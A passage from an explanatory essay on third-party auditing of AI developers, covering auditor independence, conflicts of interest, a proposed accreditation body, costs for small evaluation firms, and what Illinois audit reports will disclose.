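The Illinois act doesn't use these assurance levels. Its auditors must assess a developer's internal controls, which goes beyond testing one system, but one auditor could still check those controls much more thoroughly than another. A developer choosing between them might prefer the cheaper one. If every report had to state its assurance level, readers could at least tell how thorough the audit was.

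Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry in either direction. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. The paper calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but it doesn't treat any single safeguard as sufficient.

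### Accreditation

An accreditor decides which evaluators are competent and independent enough to do the work. Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation programme and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation. The government would approve its standards.

Accreditation doesn't change who pays, but it can make leniency riskier for the evaluator. Simunic and Stein doubted that an auditor caught cheating would lose all its clients, but an accreditor with the power to bar it from the market could make that happen. If an evaluator with four equal clients stood to lose all of them instead of half, a 25% chance of exposure would be enough to deter a cover-up, down from 50%. An accreditor could exceed that threshold by rechecking 30% of audits, provided it caught every hidden finding in them.

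Some evaluators support oversight of their own industry. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN says that a "pay-for-play business" will always appear less impartial, so someone has to supervise the auditors. Shea Brown, who runs the evaluation firm BABL AI, says accreditation should come first because clients can't tell who is qualified. Both men work for firms that could benefit from official approval, and Fathom campaigns for this kind of system.

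Accreditation could shut out small firms. If it cost $150,000 a year in fees, paperwork and security, it would take up 5% of a $3 million annual budget but 30% of a $500,000 one. Established firms may also help write the criteria and, even unintentionally, favour the way they already work.

Brundage and colleagues' plan includes endorsements for specialities, so a small biology group might not have to prove that it can audit a whole company. The accreditor could also charge fees in proportion to income. The present system isn't very open to newcomers either, because large companies that need an AI evaluation usually call one of a few well-known evaluators, according to Fathom. A credential might make it easier for a good small evaluator to win work.

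Accreditors also need standards to judge evaluators against. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the lack of technical standards for testing frontier capabilities can lead evaluators to design their studies inconsistently. An accreditor that started work before there was agreement on what makes a good test might end up checking paperwork rather than the quality of the tests.

### Before the first audit

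Legal texts can show whether a developer may choose its auditor, refuse access or keep a report secret, but not how strict the auditors will be, how many will compete for the work, or how often developers will redact something important. Auditors in Gujarat filed false reports despite strict written rules.

Audit reports in Illinois should provide better evidence from 2028, because each must name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain the methods and information they used. Staufer and colleagues rarely found details about conflicts or access in earlier evaluation reports. Researchers could also record which developers change auditors after a critical report, though six developers would produce only 30 annual reports in five years.

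The act doesn't require the reports to disclose the auditor's fee. Without that figure, researchers won't be able to tell from the reports whether the new duty has raised prices or how much of an auditor's income comes from the developer it audits.
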